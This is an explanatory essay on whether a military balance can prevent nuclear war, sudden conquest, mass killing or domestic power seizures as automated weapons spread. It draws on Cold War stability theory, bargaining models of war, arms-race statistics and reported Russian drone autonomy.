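# Can a Military Balance Prevent Catastrophe as Automated Weapons Advance?

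## What is a military balance, and which catastrophes is it meant to prevent?

A military balance is a relation between rival forces in which no side expects to gain by attacking. Governments have sought this balance for centuries by building up their own forces and joining alliances, and more recently by signing treaties that cap the weapons of both sides. The forces need not be equal. A small country behind a mountain range can be in balance with a neighbor three times as strong if the neighbor expects to lose more than it would gain by invading.

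Automated weapons, in which a machine helps find, choose or attack a target, may affect a military balance by changing what an attacker can expect to gain. Most of the terms used to discuss this problem come from the Cold War, when American and Soviet planners had to work out what made a nuclear standoff more or less dangerous.

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect failure or unacceptable punishment. Mines and anti-ship missiles along a coast deter a landing because the invader expects to lose its fleet, while a nuclear arsenal deters because the attacker expects to lose its cities. The nuclear threat works only if the weapons behind it could survive an enemy's first strike and retaliate, so nuclear states want weapons that can, known as a second-strike force. The usual example is a missile submarine on patrol, which an enemy cannot find and so cannot destroy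 in advance.

Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first when war looks likely. Two air forces that park their bombers in rows on open runways lack it, because whichever attacks first can destroy the other's bombers on the ground. Crisis stability also depends on how much time leaders have to decide. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, quote a 1985 definition by the Office of Technology Assessment, then a research office of the US Congress. Under that definition, a weapon is destabilizing if, in a crisis, it adds significant incentives to launch a nuclear attack, above all a quick one, before leaders can gather reliable information and weigh their options.

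A state attacks preemptively when it believes the other side is about to attack, and starts a preventive war when it expects to be weaker later. Crisis stability removes the reason for preemption but does much less to stop preventive war, since a government that fears for its position in ten years may see no point in waiting, even when the present is calm. Stability also doesn't rule out a war that one side simply wants. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article on AI and nuclear risk, treats a situation as stable when war would come only by deliberate choice.

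Arms-race stability, which concerns the years between crises, exists when one side's new weapons do not drive the other to build more. It is missing if one state doubles its interceptors and its rival then doubles its missiles to get past them. The security dilemma underlies many such races: what one state does to feel safe makes its rivals feel less safe. A government that buys long-range rockets to hit an invader's supply depots can also use them to hit its neighbor's airfields at the start of a war. Bunkers along a border worry a neighbor less than bombers do. The severity of the dilemma depends partly on the offense-defense balance, which is how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending, for a given effort on each side.

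Crises and arms races make each other worse. Altmann and Sauer give the example of nuclear submarines. Fear of a first strike gave states a reason to build this new class of weapon, which could carry missiles where an enemy could not find them. Altmann and Sauer also expect arms races to be fastest when a new technology seems to promise a clear advantage and neither side knows how far the other has progressed.

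### Why equal numbers are not enough

Counting weapons can be a misleading way to measure a military balance, as a simplified case from the nuclear arms race shows. Two sides each have 100 missiles, all in underground silos, and a warhead aimed at a silo destroys it 80% of the time. In the first version, every missile carries one warhead. In the second, every missile carries ten, each of which can be aimed at a different target (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs).

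| | One warhead per missile | Ten warheads per missile |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles on each side at the start | 100 | 100 |
| Missiles the attacker fires | 100 | 20 |
| Warheads aimed at each silo | 1 | 2 |
| Chance that a silo survives | 20% | 4% |
| Missiles left to the victim | 20 | about 4 |
| Missiles left to the attacker | 0 | 80 |

If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker that fires all its missiles still leaves the victim with 20. A smaller attack doesn't help, because the attacker destroys an average of only 0.8 missiles for each one it fires. With ten warheads per missile, 20 missiles carry 200 warheads, two for each silo. A silo survives only if both warheads fail, which has a 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, chance of happening, so the attacker uses 20 missiles to destroy about 96.

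More generally, if each missile carries *m* warheads, each aimed at a different silo and destroying it with probability *p*, then one missile destroys *m* × *p* missiles on average. Once that product passes 1, striking first improves the attacker's relative position. At 80% reliability, two warheads per missile are enough. The attacker can target all 100 silos with 50 missiles, leaving the victim with 20 missiles and itself with 50. Both sides start with 100 missiles in every version, but the advantage of striking first changes.

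The arithmetic ignores submarines and bombers, and it treats the two warheads' failures as independent, though whatever makes the first one miss may make the second miss too. The victim's four surviving missiles also still carry 40 warheads, enough to destroy 40 cities, so the attacker has gained little that a sane government would want. Probably the most important simplification is the assumption that the victim waits to be hit. A state that expects to lose 96 of its 100 missiles has a strong reason to launch them on warning alone, before they are destroyed. Altmann and Sauer put the time between such a warning and the warheads' arrival at 10 to 30 minutes.

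Early-warning systems can give false alarms. In 1983 the Soviet system, Oko, showed an incoming American nuclear attack. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction to his superiors instead of an attack. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes the episode as the best-known case in which a machine's error nearly set off a nuclear war.

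By the same reasoning, a modest missile defense is bad for both crisis stability and arms-race stability. A shield that can stop 40 warheads is of little use against a full attack with 1,000, but it might stop all 40 that survive a first strike in the example. The defense is therefore most useful to the side that strikes first, and its rival's obvious response is to add warheads until the shield no longer matters.

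The United States and the Soviet Union acted on this logic in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each country to two defensive sites with at most 100 interceptors each. A 1974 protocol cut the two sites to one. Each government agreed to leave most of its territory open to retaliation. Limits on multiple warheads came more slowly. The 1993 START II treaty would have banned them on land-based missiles, but it never entered into force. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in June 2002, and Russia renounced START II the next day. According to Altmann and Sauer, scares about accidental nuclear war helped persuade governments to limit missile defenses and to single out multiple-warhead missiles for reduction. Negotiators also applied the aim of stability to tanks and aircraft, chiefly in the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe.

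### From remote control to autonomy

Automation is harder to inspect than multiple warheads, which changed a missile in ways an inspector could in principle check, because it is largely software and comes in degrees.

At the bottom of the scale, a person flies the machine remotely and decides when it fires. Russia's Orion, a large reconnaissance and strike drone, works this way. Its maker advertised AI that would take over much of the operator's work, but Ukrainian specialists who examined recovered Orions found no onboard computer advanced enough for autonomy. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, therefore classes the Orion as a conventionally piloted aircraft with some automated assistance. A vehicle without a crew can still have a human controller. Unmanned systems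 carried out more than 22,000 missions on Ukraine's front lines in the first three months of 2026, but The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* warns against reading "unmanned" as "autonomous".

At the next level of automation, the operator picks the target and the machine finishes the attack. Russia's Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone made of foam and plywood, works this way in the versions CSIS describes. The operator locks onto an object in the camera image, and software tracks its contrast and motion and corrects the flight path. Jamming the radio link in the last seconds therefore no longer saves the target. The software cannot tell whether the object is a tank or a truck.

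The next kind of weapon selects and fires at targets itself while a person watches and can stop it. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship, can run in this mode. The Pentagon calls such weapons operator-supervised, and the case for them is speed. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs machine* argues that more people may die in a mass drone attack if a person must approve every shot than if the gun fires by itself under rules set beforehand. Altmann and Sauer would call many of these defensive systems "automatic" instead of autonomous, because they repeat programmed actions against objects such as incoming shells in a fairly predictable setting, though they concede that the line is blurry.

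At the top of the scale, nobody supervises the attack. Most governments and campaigners define an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. CSIS judges that Russia has probably fielded one in the V2U, a small attack drone that uses an image-recognition program to search for vehicles, buildings and people. V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained cellular modems, which an operator could have used to communicate with them. Those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other outside link, but did carry a computer powerful enough to run the recognition software. The missing modem shows that nobody was steering, but a drone without one could still have been flying to fixed coordinates rather than choosing its own target, so CSIS also relies on the recovered software and the drones' behavior in flight.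 Much of this evidence comes from Ukrainian examiners, who have access to the wreckage but are also a party to the war.

CSIS also reports that V2Us fly in groups of six or seven and regroup after losses, perhaps by recognizing markings painted on one another's wings. If CSIS's inference is right, the V2Us are an early form of swarm, many drones that coordinate with one another instead of being steered individually.

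None of this requires modern AI. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, can find and attack radar transmitters by itself, according to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on a newer drone. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, observe that the usual definition covers even landmines. They think it is far too broad for most purposes, but usable as a base for more specific terms. Stricter definitions also cause problems. Britain's defense ministry once reserved "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, treats the lack of an agreed meaning as a critical gap in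 American policy.

Lundgren and Wood propose asking about each function separately: who finds the target, who tracks it, and who decides to strike. A strike on July 6, 2026, shows why that helps. A Russian drone exploded beside a gas station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) uses the broad label. But according to *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (The Insider, 2026), which relays the New York Times's investigation, operators had sent the drone to that gas station, and its software, reportedly trained to recognize propane tanks, selected a target only on the final stretch. The drone then failed to get around a building. It was autonomous under the usual definition, though a person had made the decision that put civilians in danger.

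According to The Cipher Brief, weapons that select their own targets were still rare in 2026, and most systems used automation to steer through jamming or to home in on a target in the final approach. But rivals may react before fully autonomous weapons become common. Small Wars Journal (2026), discussing a disputed report that Ukraine had tested fully autonomous drones, notes that states can start to adapt their doctrine and purchases before the facts are established. Suspicion is enough to create a security dilemma, and outside observers can see very little of a weapon's software that would allay it.

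### Four catastrophes

Four fears recur among people who worry about automated weapons, and a military balance bears on each differently.

The oldest of these catastrophes is nuclear war between great powers. It could begin with a deliberate decision, with a preemptive attack by a government that believes it is about to lose its missiles, or with a false alarm that, unlike the one Stanislav Petrov caught in 1983, is mistaken for a real attack. Cold War planners developed their ideas of stability mainly to prevent the last two. Automation could raise the risk in several ways. For example, better sensors might find the submarines and mobile launchers on which retaliation depends, and faster conventional fighting might leave leaders less time to think.

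Sudden conquest is a different danger because it can happen even if the attacker correctly judges that it would win easily. A state might gain a decisive advantage, meaning a lead in automated forces, or in the AI behind them, large enough to impose its will on all others. The balance would then have disappeared, possibly within a few years, and rivals who saw this coming would be tempted to start a preventive war.

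The third fear is mass killing by a small group. Nuclear weapons still take a state's effort to build. Altmann and Sauer stress that autonomous weapons need no ores or centrifuges, and crude versions may be within reach of minor states and perhaps non-state groups. Investigators keep finding Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a civilian computer that costs several hundred dollars, in Russian drones. The Insider reports that Nvidia told the New York Times it cannot trace each one after resale. A group that buys such parts may have no territory to threaten and no army to balance against.

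The last catastrophe is the seizure of power at home. A ruler who wants to overturn a constitution has so far needed soldiers and police to carry out the orders, and sometimes they refuse. The Moscow coup of August 1991 collapsed in part because elite troops would not storm the parliament building. Weapons that a few loyal operators could run would weaken that check. Two states could be in perfect balance with each other while a ruler seized power in this way inside one or both of them.

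## When does a balance of power keep the peace, and when does it fail?

Scholars of war have argued for decades about whether two rivals are safer when they are equally strong or when one is clearly stronger. The balance-of-power school favors equality, because a state facing an equal has to limit its demands. Quincy Wright, a member of this school, expected great instability between any two states that were not nearly equal, unless their frontiers were far apart or hard to cross. A. F. K. Organski, a founder of the preponderance-of-power school, which favors clear superiority, reasoned that a much stronger state can get what it wants without fighting, while its weaker rival would be foolish to fight.

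Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, points out that each school overlooks one of two opposing effects. When one of two equal rivals grows weaker, it becomes more likely to give in to any particular demand, as Organski expected. But the stronger state knows this and will demand more, and its rival may fight rather than accept the larger demand. Neither school had shown which effect is bigger. Finding out requires comparing what a state could get by fighting with what it could get by negotiating.

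### Why war needs a further cause

War destroys things that both sides value. If the two sides could foresee roughly how a war would end, they could agree to that result in advance and avoid the destruction. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) treats their failure to do so as the main puzzle about war and explains it with a simple bargaining model.

Two states, A and B, dispute something worth 1, such as a stretch of territory. If they fight, A wins everything with probability *p*, and B wins everything otherwise. Whoever wins, A suffers war damage of *a* and B suffers *b*, in the same units. Fighting is therefore worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B. A prefers any share larger than *p* − *a* to war, and B prefers any settlement that gives A less than *p* + *b*. Because *a* and *b* are positive, there is always a range of settlements between those two numbers that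 both sides prefer to fighting.

Fearon illustrates this with two people dividing $100. Each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum, with an even chance of winning, so fighting is worth $30 to each. Both would therefore do better with any split that gives each of them between $30 and $70. If one of them instead has an 80% chance of winning, fighting is worth $60 to the stronger person and nothing to the weaker one, so they should settle on a split that gives the stronger person between $60 and $100. The terms are much worse for the weaker person, but the range of splits that both prefer to fighting is still $40 wide. On this reasoning, a shift in power should change who gets what without causing a war.

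The result depends on three assumptions. There must be a true probability that A would win, even if neither side knows it. Leaders must not enjoy risking defeat. And the states must be able to divide what they are fighting over, or offset an uneven division with money or concessions on other issues. Fearon thinks they usually can, and mentions that the United States bought Louisiana from France. But he concedes that France and Prussia could hardly have let two princes take turns on the Spanish throne in 1870. He also leaves out irrational leaders and those who profit from wars while others suffer the harm, though he considers both important in practice.

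That leaves two main reasons why rational states might still fight. One is private information. Each side knows things about its own forces that the other doesn't, and has a reason to exaggerate or hide them. If both people in the $100 example are certain of winning, each values fighting at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy them both. Even if they are less certain, the range disappears at these costs once their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 140%, for example when each expects a 75% chance.

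Fearon's main historical example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Japan had far better intelligence about Russian forces in the region than Russia had about Japan's, and Japanese leaders knew how much a decade of reform had improved their army. Russia's leaders thought Japan would not dare to attack, so they repeatedly rejected compromises over Korea and Manchuria. Japan could not easily correct this mistake, because Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and a convincing explanation of how Japan planned to win would have helped Russia stop it.

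The other reason is that no court or police force can make states keep their promises. A settlement that both sides prefer to war is of little use if one side will later have the power and incentive to break it.

Private information and unenforceable promises are nearly always present in international politics, but wars are rare. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, therefore objects that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. He thinks whether a particular war breaks out is partly a matter of chance. Fearon had accepted part of this criticism in advance, but argued that researchers need to know how war can happen at all before they can explain why it happens in one crisis and not another.

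### A promise the rising side cannot keep

A shift in power can cause a war that both sides would rather avoid. In a simple example, two states divide a pie worth 1 in each of two periods. A war in the first period decides who gets the pie in both periods, and each side loses *c* once by fighting. One state is rising, with a 0.3 chance of winning a war in the first period and a higher chance in the second, when it will also set the terms of any settlement.

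| | Chance rises from 0.3 to 0.7 | Chance rises from 0.3 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Declining side's gain from fighting now | 1.4 − *c* | 1.4 − *c* |
| The most it can get in period 1 by waiting | 1 | 1 |
| What it then gets in period 2 | 0.3 − *c* | 0.5 − *c* |
| Total from waiting | at most 1.3 − *c* | at most 1.5 − *c* |
| Result | War | Peace is possible |

If the declining side fights now, it has a 0.7 chance of winning both pies, which is worth 1.4 − *c*, where *c* is the cost of war. If it waits, the rising side can offer at most the whole first pie. In the second period, the rising side will concede only enough to prevent a war, which is 0.3 − *c* if its chance of winning has risen to 0.7. Waiting therefore yields at most 1.3 − *c*, so the declining side attacks.

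The rising side would promise a larger share of the second pie, since a war now leaves it with only 0.6 − *c*. But the declining side knows that the promise will be worthless once its rival is stronger. If the rival's chance of winning will grow only to 0.5, no such promise is necessary. The rising side can hand over nine-tenths of the first pie, which brings the declining side's total to 1.4 − *c*, and keep 0.6 + *c* for itself. In this example, the declining side fights whenever its rival's chance of winning will more than double.

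The cost of war, *c*, makes no difference to the result for values up to 0.3, and above 0.4 the war is no longer worth starting. The cost doesn't matter within that first range because the rising side sets the terms in the second period, and it can offer the declining side less when that side has more to lose from war. If the declining side set the terms instead, it could keep 0.3 + *c* of the second pie and would attack only if *c* were below 0.05.

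*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) analyzes a longer version of this game in which the declining side makes the offers and a war destroys a fraction *d* of everything in dispute. If both sides care enough about the future, the declining side is sure to fight when the rise in its rival's chance of winning, multiplied by 1 − *d*, is greater than *d*. The threshold is just over 11 percentage points if war destroys 10% of what is in dispute, and 25 points if it destroys 20%. If war destroys half or more, no rise is large enough. The prospect of a destructive war can thus keep the peace through quite large shifts in power. This protection is weaker when a state expects automated weapons to give it a quick victory with little destruction.

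In both versions, the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. Fearon gives the example of Germany in 1914, whose leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Even without attacking, a stronger Russia could have pressed harder in the Balkans and endangered Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. A Russian promise to hold back wasn't worth proposing because it so plainly couldn't be enforced. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war but didn't cause the war on its own, because they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way.

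The advantage of striking first creates the same problem over days instead of years. Suppose that each side would win 70% of the time if it attacked first and 30% if it were attacked, and that each loses the equivalent of 0.15 of the prize by fighting. Each then wants more than 0.55 of the prize to hold back, and the two demands add up to more than the whole prize. Powell argues in his later article that a state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first, which is itself a shift in power. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage has ever caused a war by itself. Europe's leaders in 1914 held extreme views about the value of attacking first, yet they had lived in peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks it more likely that such advantages narrow the range of possible settlements and make other disagreements harder to resolve.

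### The gap between power and benefits

Powell's 1996 article addresses the dispute between the two schools with a model in which two states take turns proposing how to divide a territory. Either can accept the other's offer, make a counteroffer or attack. Each knows the probability of winning but not how willing the other is to accept the losses of war. A state content with the present division could offer its rival enough to satisfy even the government most willing to fight, but it usually does better by offering somewhat less and accepting some risk of war.

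In this model, the probability of war depends on the gap, *g*, between the division of power and the current division of benefits. If each side thinks the other's cost of war is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the probability is *g* − *g*² for gaps up to 0.5 and 25% for larger gaps.

| Division of power | Division of benefits | Gap | Probability of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 50–50 | 0 | 0% |
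| 80–20 | 80–20 | 0 | 0% |
| 80–20 | 50–50 | 0.3 | 21% |
| 50–50 | 80–20 | 0.3 | 21% |

Equal power is safe only when the benefits are also equal. An 80–20 split is just as safe if the stronger state already holds 80% of the benefits, because then neither side expects to gain enough from war to outweigh the costs. The percentages follow from the made-up range of costs and shouldn't be read as forecasts. The main result, that war is least likely when benefits match power, holds whatever the exact distribution of costs, as long as the states don't enjoy taking risks.

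This matters for proposals to balance automated forces by number. A treaty that gave two rivals equal fleets of drones might make war more likely if one of them held most of the disputed territory and had been strong enough to keep it. But the model has only two states, so it cannot show how alliances form against a would-be conqueror. In the model, power also stays fixed and neither side gains by striking first, but new weapons could change both conditions.

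### What the statistics show

Researchers have counted wars to test whether equal strength keeps the peace, and their results conflict. Powell lists most of the results available by the mid-1990s. Singer, Bremer and Stuckey compared the concentration of strength among the major powers with the amount of war between 1820 and 1965. They found that an even distribution was more stable in the nineteenth century and a concentrated one in the twentieth. Siverson and Tennefoss, who studied international conflicts from 1815 to 1965, found equality safer. Moul found equality more dangerous in disputes among Europe's great powers from 1815 to 1939, as did Kim for great-power wars. Neither Maoz nor Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman found a significant relation. Mansfield found war least likely when strength was either very evenly spread or very concentrated.

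Powell's model may explain why studies that measure only power give different answers in different periods. The risk of war may depend on the gap between power and benefits, which those studies don't capture. Powell admits that nobody has a good way to measure how satisfied a state is with what it has, so his explanation is hard to test.

Changes in power seem to matter more than its level. In *The War Ledger* (1980), Organski and Jacek Kugler sorted 20 periods of rivalry between leading powers. They found no major wars in the four periods when the rivals were unequal, or in the six when they were equal but neither was overtaking the other. All five wars came in the ten periods when one rival was overtaking the other. That pattern fits the two-period example. But the sample is tiny, and the same world war can be counted more than once, for different pairs of states.

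The evidence on arms races had a similar history. In *Arms Races and Escalation*, Michael Wallace (1979) examined 99 serious disputes involving major powers between 1816 and 1965. He used the growth of both sides' military spending in the preceding years to decide which pairs had been in an arms race. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 ended in war, compared with 3 of the other 71.

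Paul Diehl reexamined the question in 1983 and found a much weaker link between arms races and war. Wallace had split the two world wars into many separate pairs of states, so a handful of events accounted for most of his wars. Diehl combined these pairs and used a simpler test for an arms race, which required both rivals to have raised military spending by at least 8% a year for three years. By his count, only a quarter of the disputes that followed such a build-up became wars, and 10 of the 13 wars had no such build-up before them.

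Later research reached conclusions between these two. In the 1990s, Susan Sample compared the rival measures and found that mutual build-ups made disputes more likely to escalate, but that this link weakened in the nuclear age. Wallace and Diehl had looked only at disputes that had already begun, so they could not tell whether arms races prevent disputes from starting. *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (Gibler, Rider and Hutchison, 2005) addressed this by identifying arms races between long-standing rivals whether or not a dispute followed. It found that rivals in arms races had more disputes and more wars.

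None of these studies can easily separate cause from effect, since states that expect a war have good reason to arm for it. But Powell's 2006 article describes one way arming could cause war. A state that expects to pay for deterrence indefinitely may decide that one war to remove the threat would be cheaper. Automated weapons could raise or lower the cost of maintaining a balance. Cheap drones might lower it, while a contest to build ever larger data centers would raise it.

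### Strength that nobody can count

In Fearon's model, war has two causes: private information and promises that cannot be kept. AI seems most likely to upset a balance of power through these same causes.

States can count aircraft and missiles, at least roughly. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that AI is harder to count and that existing tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Rival governments may therefore disagree about who is ahead and go to war, each believing it has a good chance of winning. Rendall and colleagues add that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its computer networks. Like Japan in 1904, the rival could not prove its advantage without losing it, because the victim would close the gap once it learned of the break-in.

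Several features of the technology make military strength harder to measure. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) note in *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper based partly on interviews with American security officials and experts, that a model given more computing power to reason with can often solve a problem it would otherwise fail. The same software may therefore be much stronger in a country with more chips. A model can also excel in one narrow field, such as breaking into networks, and be ordinary in others. An army may also fail to use what it has, which Richard Danzig, a former US secretary of the navy interviewed for the paper, compared to being served a feast with one's jaw wired shut.

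Pruet and colleagues suggest tracking two simple quantities. National Inference Compute would measure how much model output of a given quality a country can produce continuously. Compute Mobilization Latency would measure how long a government needs to redirect that capacity in an emergency. Figures like these would help, but they measure only the inputs to military power. Pruet and colleagues leave open whether a country with ten times as much computing power would make discoveries decisively faster, and without an answer nobody can estimate a country's chance of winning from its computing power.

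Fearon suspected that complexity might be a larger part of the problem than private information. By complexity he meant that analysts who have the same facts can still disagree about how a war would go. He knew of no clear case in which leaders in a crisis had lowered their estimate of their own chances because the other side stood firm. If complexity does matter more, inspections and shared data would help less with AI than they did with missiles, because two general staffs could study the same drone software and still disagree about what it would do in battle.

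However, governments can be uncertain about who would win a war without being optimistic. Two governments that have no idea whose systems would prevail may each put their chances at one half, and in Fearon's model they should then settle. The danger comes from shared overconfidence and from estimates of the systems inflated by commanders or suppliers with an interest in promoting them.

Fighting elsewhere can correct such estimates. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, describe smaller wars as testing grounds for military AI. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since its records begin in 1946. A weapon that works in one of these wars gives outsiders evidence that a parade cannot. But Kempkey and colleagues also expect these demonstrations to speed up military competition, because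 each success gives rivals something to copy. They already see China, Russia, Iran and North Korea exchanging what they learn. They say little about how large the effect would be.

### How fast could power shift?

Pruet and colleagues consider two countries, one permanently behind the other in AI. If AI improves gradually as countries spend more on it (the right column of the two-period table), the trailing country has little reason to attack, because it would lose by fighting and could live with the results of waiting. If AI's abilities jump suddenly past some threshold (the left column), the trailing country may expect to suffer more from its rival's next advance than from a war now.

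They describe one way a jump could occur. A military plan may contain a trap, a move that looks good for the first several steps and turns out badly later. If one side's AI can reliably think ten steps ahead and a typical trap closes after twelve, improvements make little difference until the AI can think twelve steps ahead. After that, its owner can set traps that the other side cannot see. A steady increase in computing power would then suddenly change the chance of winning.

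Change may also come more slowly. The skeptics cited by Rendall and colleagues observe that even a brilliant design has to go through procurement, production and training, and spies may copy an advance before it gives anyone a decisive advantage. Fearon has argued more recently that countermeasures would defeat many of the feared attacks on nuclear forces, even if a superintelligent system planned them. An AI model can improve in months, but an army usually needs years to reorganize around it, which gives rivals time to respond. Pruet and colleagues point out that simply believing there is time to respond is stabilizing.

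Believing that the balance is about to shift is dangerous even when the belief is false, because in Fearon's model the declining side acts on its forecast of the balance. Forecasts about AI vary enormously, and skepticism may favor peace for now. Rendall and colleagues suspect that many policymakers regard superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, as science fiction, and so see no reason for a preventive war. That could change quickly if a rival's systems were visibly improving themselves, although it is far from clear that an attack on an AI project would succeed.

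AI also raises the stakes of some territorial disputes. Powell's 2006 article applies the same logic to bargaining over sources of military strength, as Czechoslovakia was in 1938. A state may refuse a concession it could otherwise accept because conceding would weaken it in the next round of talks. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, may now be such a case. Rendall and colleagues expect a race for AI to make a crisis there more likely to end in war.

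### Is there an AI arms race?

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), the American defense analyst Paul Scharre argues that the AI competition between the United States and China is not an arms race, though officials and journalists often call it one. As academics usually define it, an arms race requires rivals to increase their military spending or forces unusually fast in response to each other. Scharre found no such increase. One estimate he used put the Pentagon's spending on AI research and development at about $5 billion in 2020, less than 1% of its budget. He also regards AI as a general-purpose technology, more like electricity or the computer than a battleship, so countries can adopt it without racing for a weapon.

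Scharre fears that the competition will speed up warfare until people lose control of it. He also worries about calling it a race, since governments that believe they are in one may cut short their testing and field unsafe systems. Rendall and colleagues see no sign yet that China is bent on racing to superintelligence, and they also warn that American talk of winning could provoke such a race.

Scharre's case is probably weakest in its reliance on defense spending. Pruet and colleagues report that private investment in AI in the United States exceeded $100 billion in 2024, and that the largest data-center companies were spending several times that amount in 2025. The Pentagon's entire budget for research, development and testing in 2025 was about $140 billion. If civilian models will change the military balance, two countries could be racing hard while their defense budgets looked normal.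 Kempkey and colleagues, who study battlefields instead of budgets, consider arms-race dynamics already observable. In any case, Wallace and his successors all measured military build-ups, so their findings are a poor guide here.

### States that do not want a balance

A balance also has to survive governments that want to overturn it. In *Strategic Stability and the Global Race for Technology Leadership*, Ford (2020), then a senior arms-control official at the US State Department, defines stability as a situation in which no great power can improve its position by attacking another, much as Fearon's model implies. Ford notes that a state seeking fundamental change does not welcome such a situation. That state may still find stability useful for a time, because it offers protection from stronger rivals while the state builds strength for a later challenge. The state can also use the standoff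 as cover for smaller acts of aggression, on the assumption that nobody will risk a great war to stop them.

Ford had China in mind, and he was an American official describing a rival's aims, but the general point doesn't depend on his account. Powell's 2006 article uses the example of Britain in the 1930s. Britain became less willing to settle as it learned what Hitler wanted, so uncertainty about him was not the whole problem. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east, he could see no way of accommodating him.

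However, a balance can keep the peace even if its members dislike it, because an ambitious government that expects to lose a war still has a reason not to start one. Such ambition becomes dangerous when the government expects to win, or when it is growing stronger so fast that its rivals would rather fight now than later. Ford's objection is therefore strongest against a balance that freezes current forces without accounting for future technology.

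His remedy is for democracies to deny China advanced technology while they speed up their own innovation. In the two-period example, this could prevent war by slowing a rival's rise. But if the restrictions work so well that China expects to fall steadily further behind, China becomes the declining side and has a reason to act before the gap widens. Fearon mentions the opposite approach from classical European diplomacy, in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make gains of their own, which reduced their incentive to attack it. A country with a growing lead in AI could in principle do something similar by sharing part of the technology or limiting its own military use of it, if its rivals could check that it did.

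## Does automation favor the attacker or the defender, and could states arm for defense only?

Each side's chance of winning a war, which Fearon's model takes as given, depends partly on how hard it is to attack. If automated weapons make conquest easier, equal neighbors have more to fear from each other, but if they make it harder, a small state may be safe beside a large one. Analysts disagree about which is happening, partly because they measure the offense-defense balance in different ways.

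### How to measure the balance

The usual measure of the offense-defense balance is cost. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann compare the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the defender's deployed forces. If an invader must spend $3 billion to overcome defenses worth $1 billion, the balance is 3 to 1. Another common measure is the chance that an aggressor would conquer a state with similar resources.

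Both measures concern taking land, and attackers often want something else. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists other meanings of "offense-defense balance", including how much damage an attack does and how much effort it takes. A weapon can favor defenders by one measure and attackers by another, for example by making a city almost impossible to capture but very easy to burn. The paper concludes that asking which side the balance favors is probably not very useful, because the aim should be to help defenders in either case. But a government choosing between tanks and mines can hardly avoid asking which side each weapon favors.

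Some scholars think it is a mistake to focus on weapons. In *Military Power* (2004), Stephen Biddle argues that battles depend as much on how an army uses its forces as on their number or technology. If so, the same drones could favor the attacker in one war and the defender in another. *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (Blagden 2021) defends the older idea that technology, geography and human factors together produce a balance between attack and defense that affects how likely and how severe war is.

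### When both sides build more

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows that the balance between attack and defense, measured by cost, can shift simply because both sides have more of the same weapons. Even if $3 billion of attacking forces can beat $1 billion of defenses, $6 billion may not beat $2 billion.

In their model of an invasion, the attacker can try to break through at several points along the front. The defender doesn't know which ones the attacker will choose, so it spreads its troops evenly. The attacker masses at a few of them, up to the number of troops that can usefully fight in one place. Defenders fight from cover, so the attacker loses more than one soldier for each defender it overcomes. In the table, the front has 10 points, each with room for 1,000 attackers, and the attacker loses two soldiers per defender.

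| Troops on each side | Defenders at each point | Points attacked | Attackers lost at each | Attackers who break through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 200 | 800 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 2 | 400 | 1,200 |
| 3,000 | 300 | 3 | 600 | 1,200 |
| 4,000 | 400 | 4 | 800 | 800 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 5 | 1,000 | 0 |

When two equal armies grow together, the growth at first helps the attacker, who can overwhelm a few thinly held points. Once the defender has enough troops to hold the whole front, further growth helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. They suggest that France might have fared better in 1940 if both sides had spent twice as much, because France could then have afforded to extend the Maginot Line, its chain of border forts, along the Belgian frontier that the German plan exploited.

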